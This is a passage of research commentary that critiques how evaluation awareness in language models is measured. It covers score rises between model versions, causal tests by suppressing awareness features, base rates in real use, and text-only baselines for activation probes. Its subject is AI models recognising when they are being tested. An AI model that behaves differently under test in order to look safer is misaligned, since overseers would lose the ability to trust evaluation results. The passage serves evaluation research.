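The rise from 35% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 is more informative, because constant error rates can't produce a rise. But the error rates may differ between the models, since the tools interpret different activations in each.

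A high score also implies that awareness influenced a choice, but a judge who sees a connection between a reading and a choice hasn't tested whether one caused the other. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the task would be a better test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* mentions that Anthropic steered an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against features that had become more prominent during its alignment training.

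To attribute an *ability* to recognise tests, Anthropic would also need to know how often high scores occur in real use. If Mythos 5.2 also scored at least 6 on 43% of real conversations, a high score would be no evidence of a test, and the model would be suspicious without being able to tell tests from real use. The earlier study of Claude Opus 4.6 included a small comparison with ordinary coding work.

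Even a large difference in a model's activations between tests and real use could come from the wording of the prompts. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the text scored 92% to 98%, because the conversations had been written to reveal those facts. Test prompts may be just as easy to recognise from their text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used linear probes to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. A classifier given only those prompts would show how much of the probes' success requires the model's activations. A fairer test would use pairs of nearly identical tasks, one real and one staged, and check whether the probes' outputs still differ.
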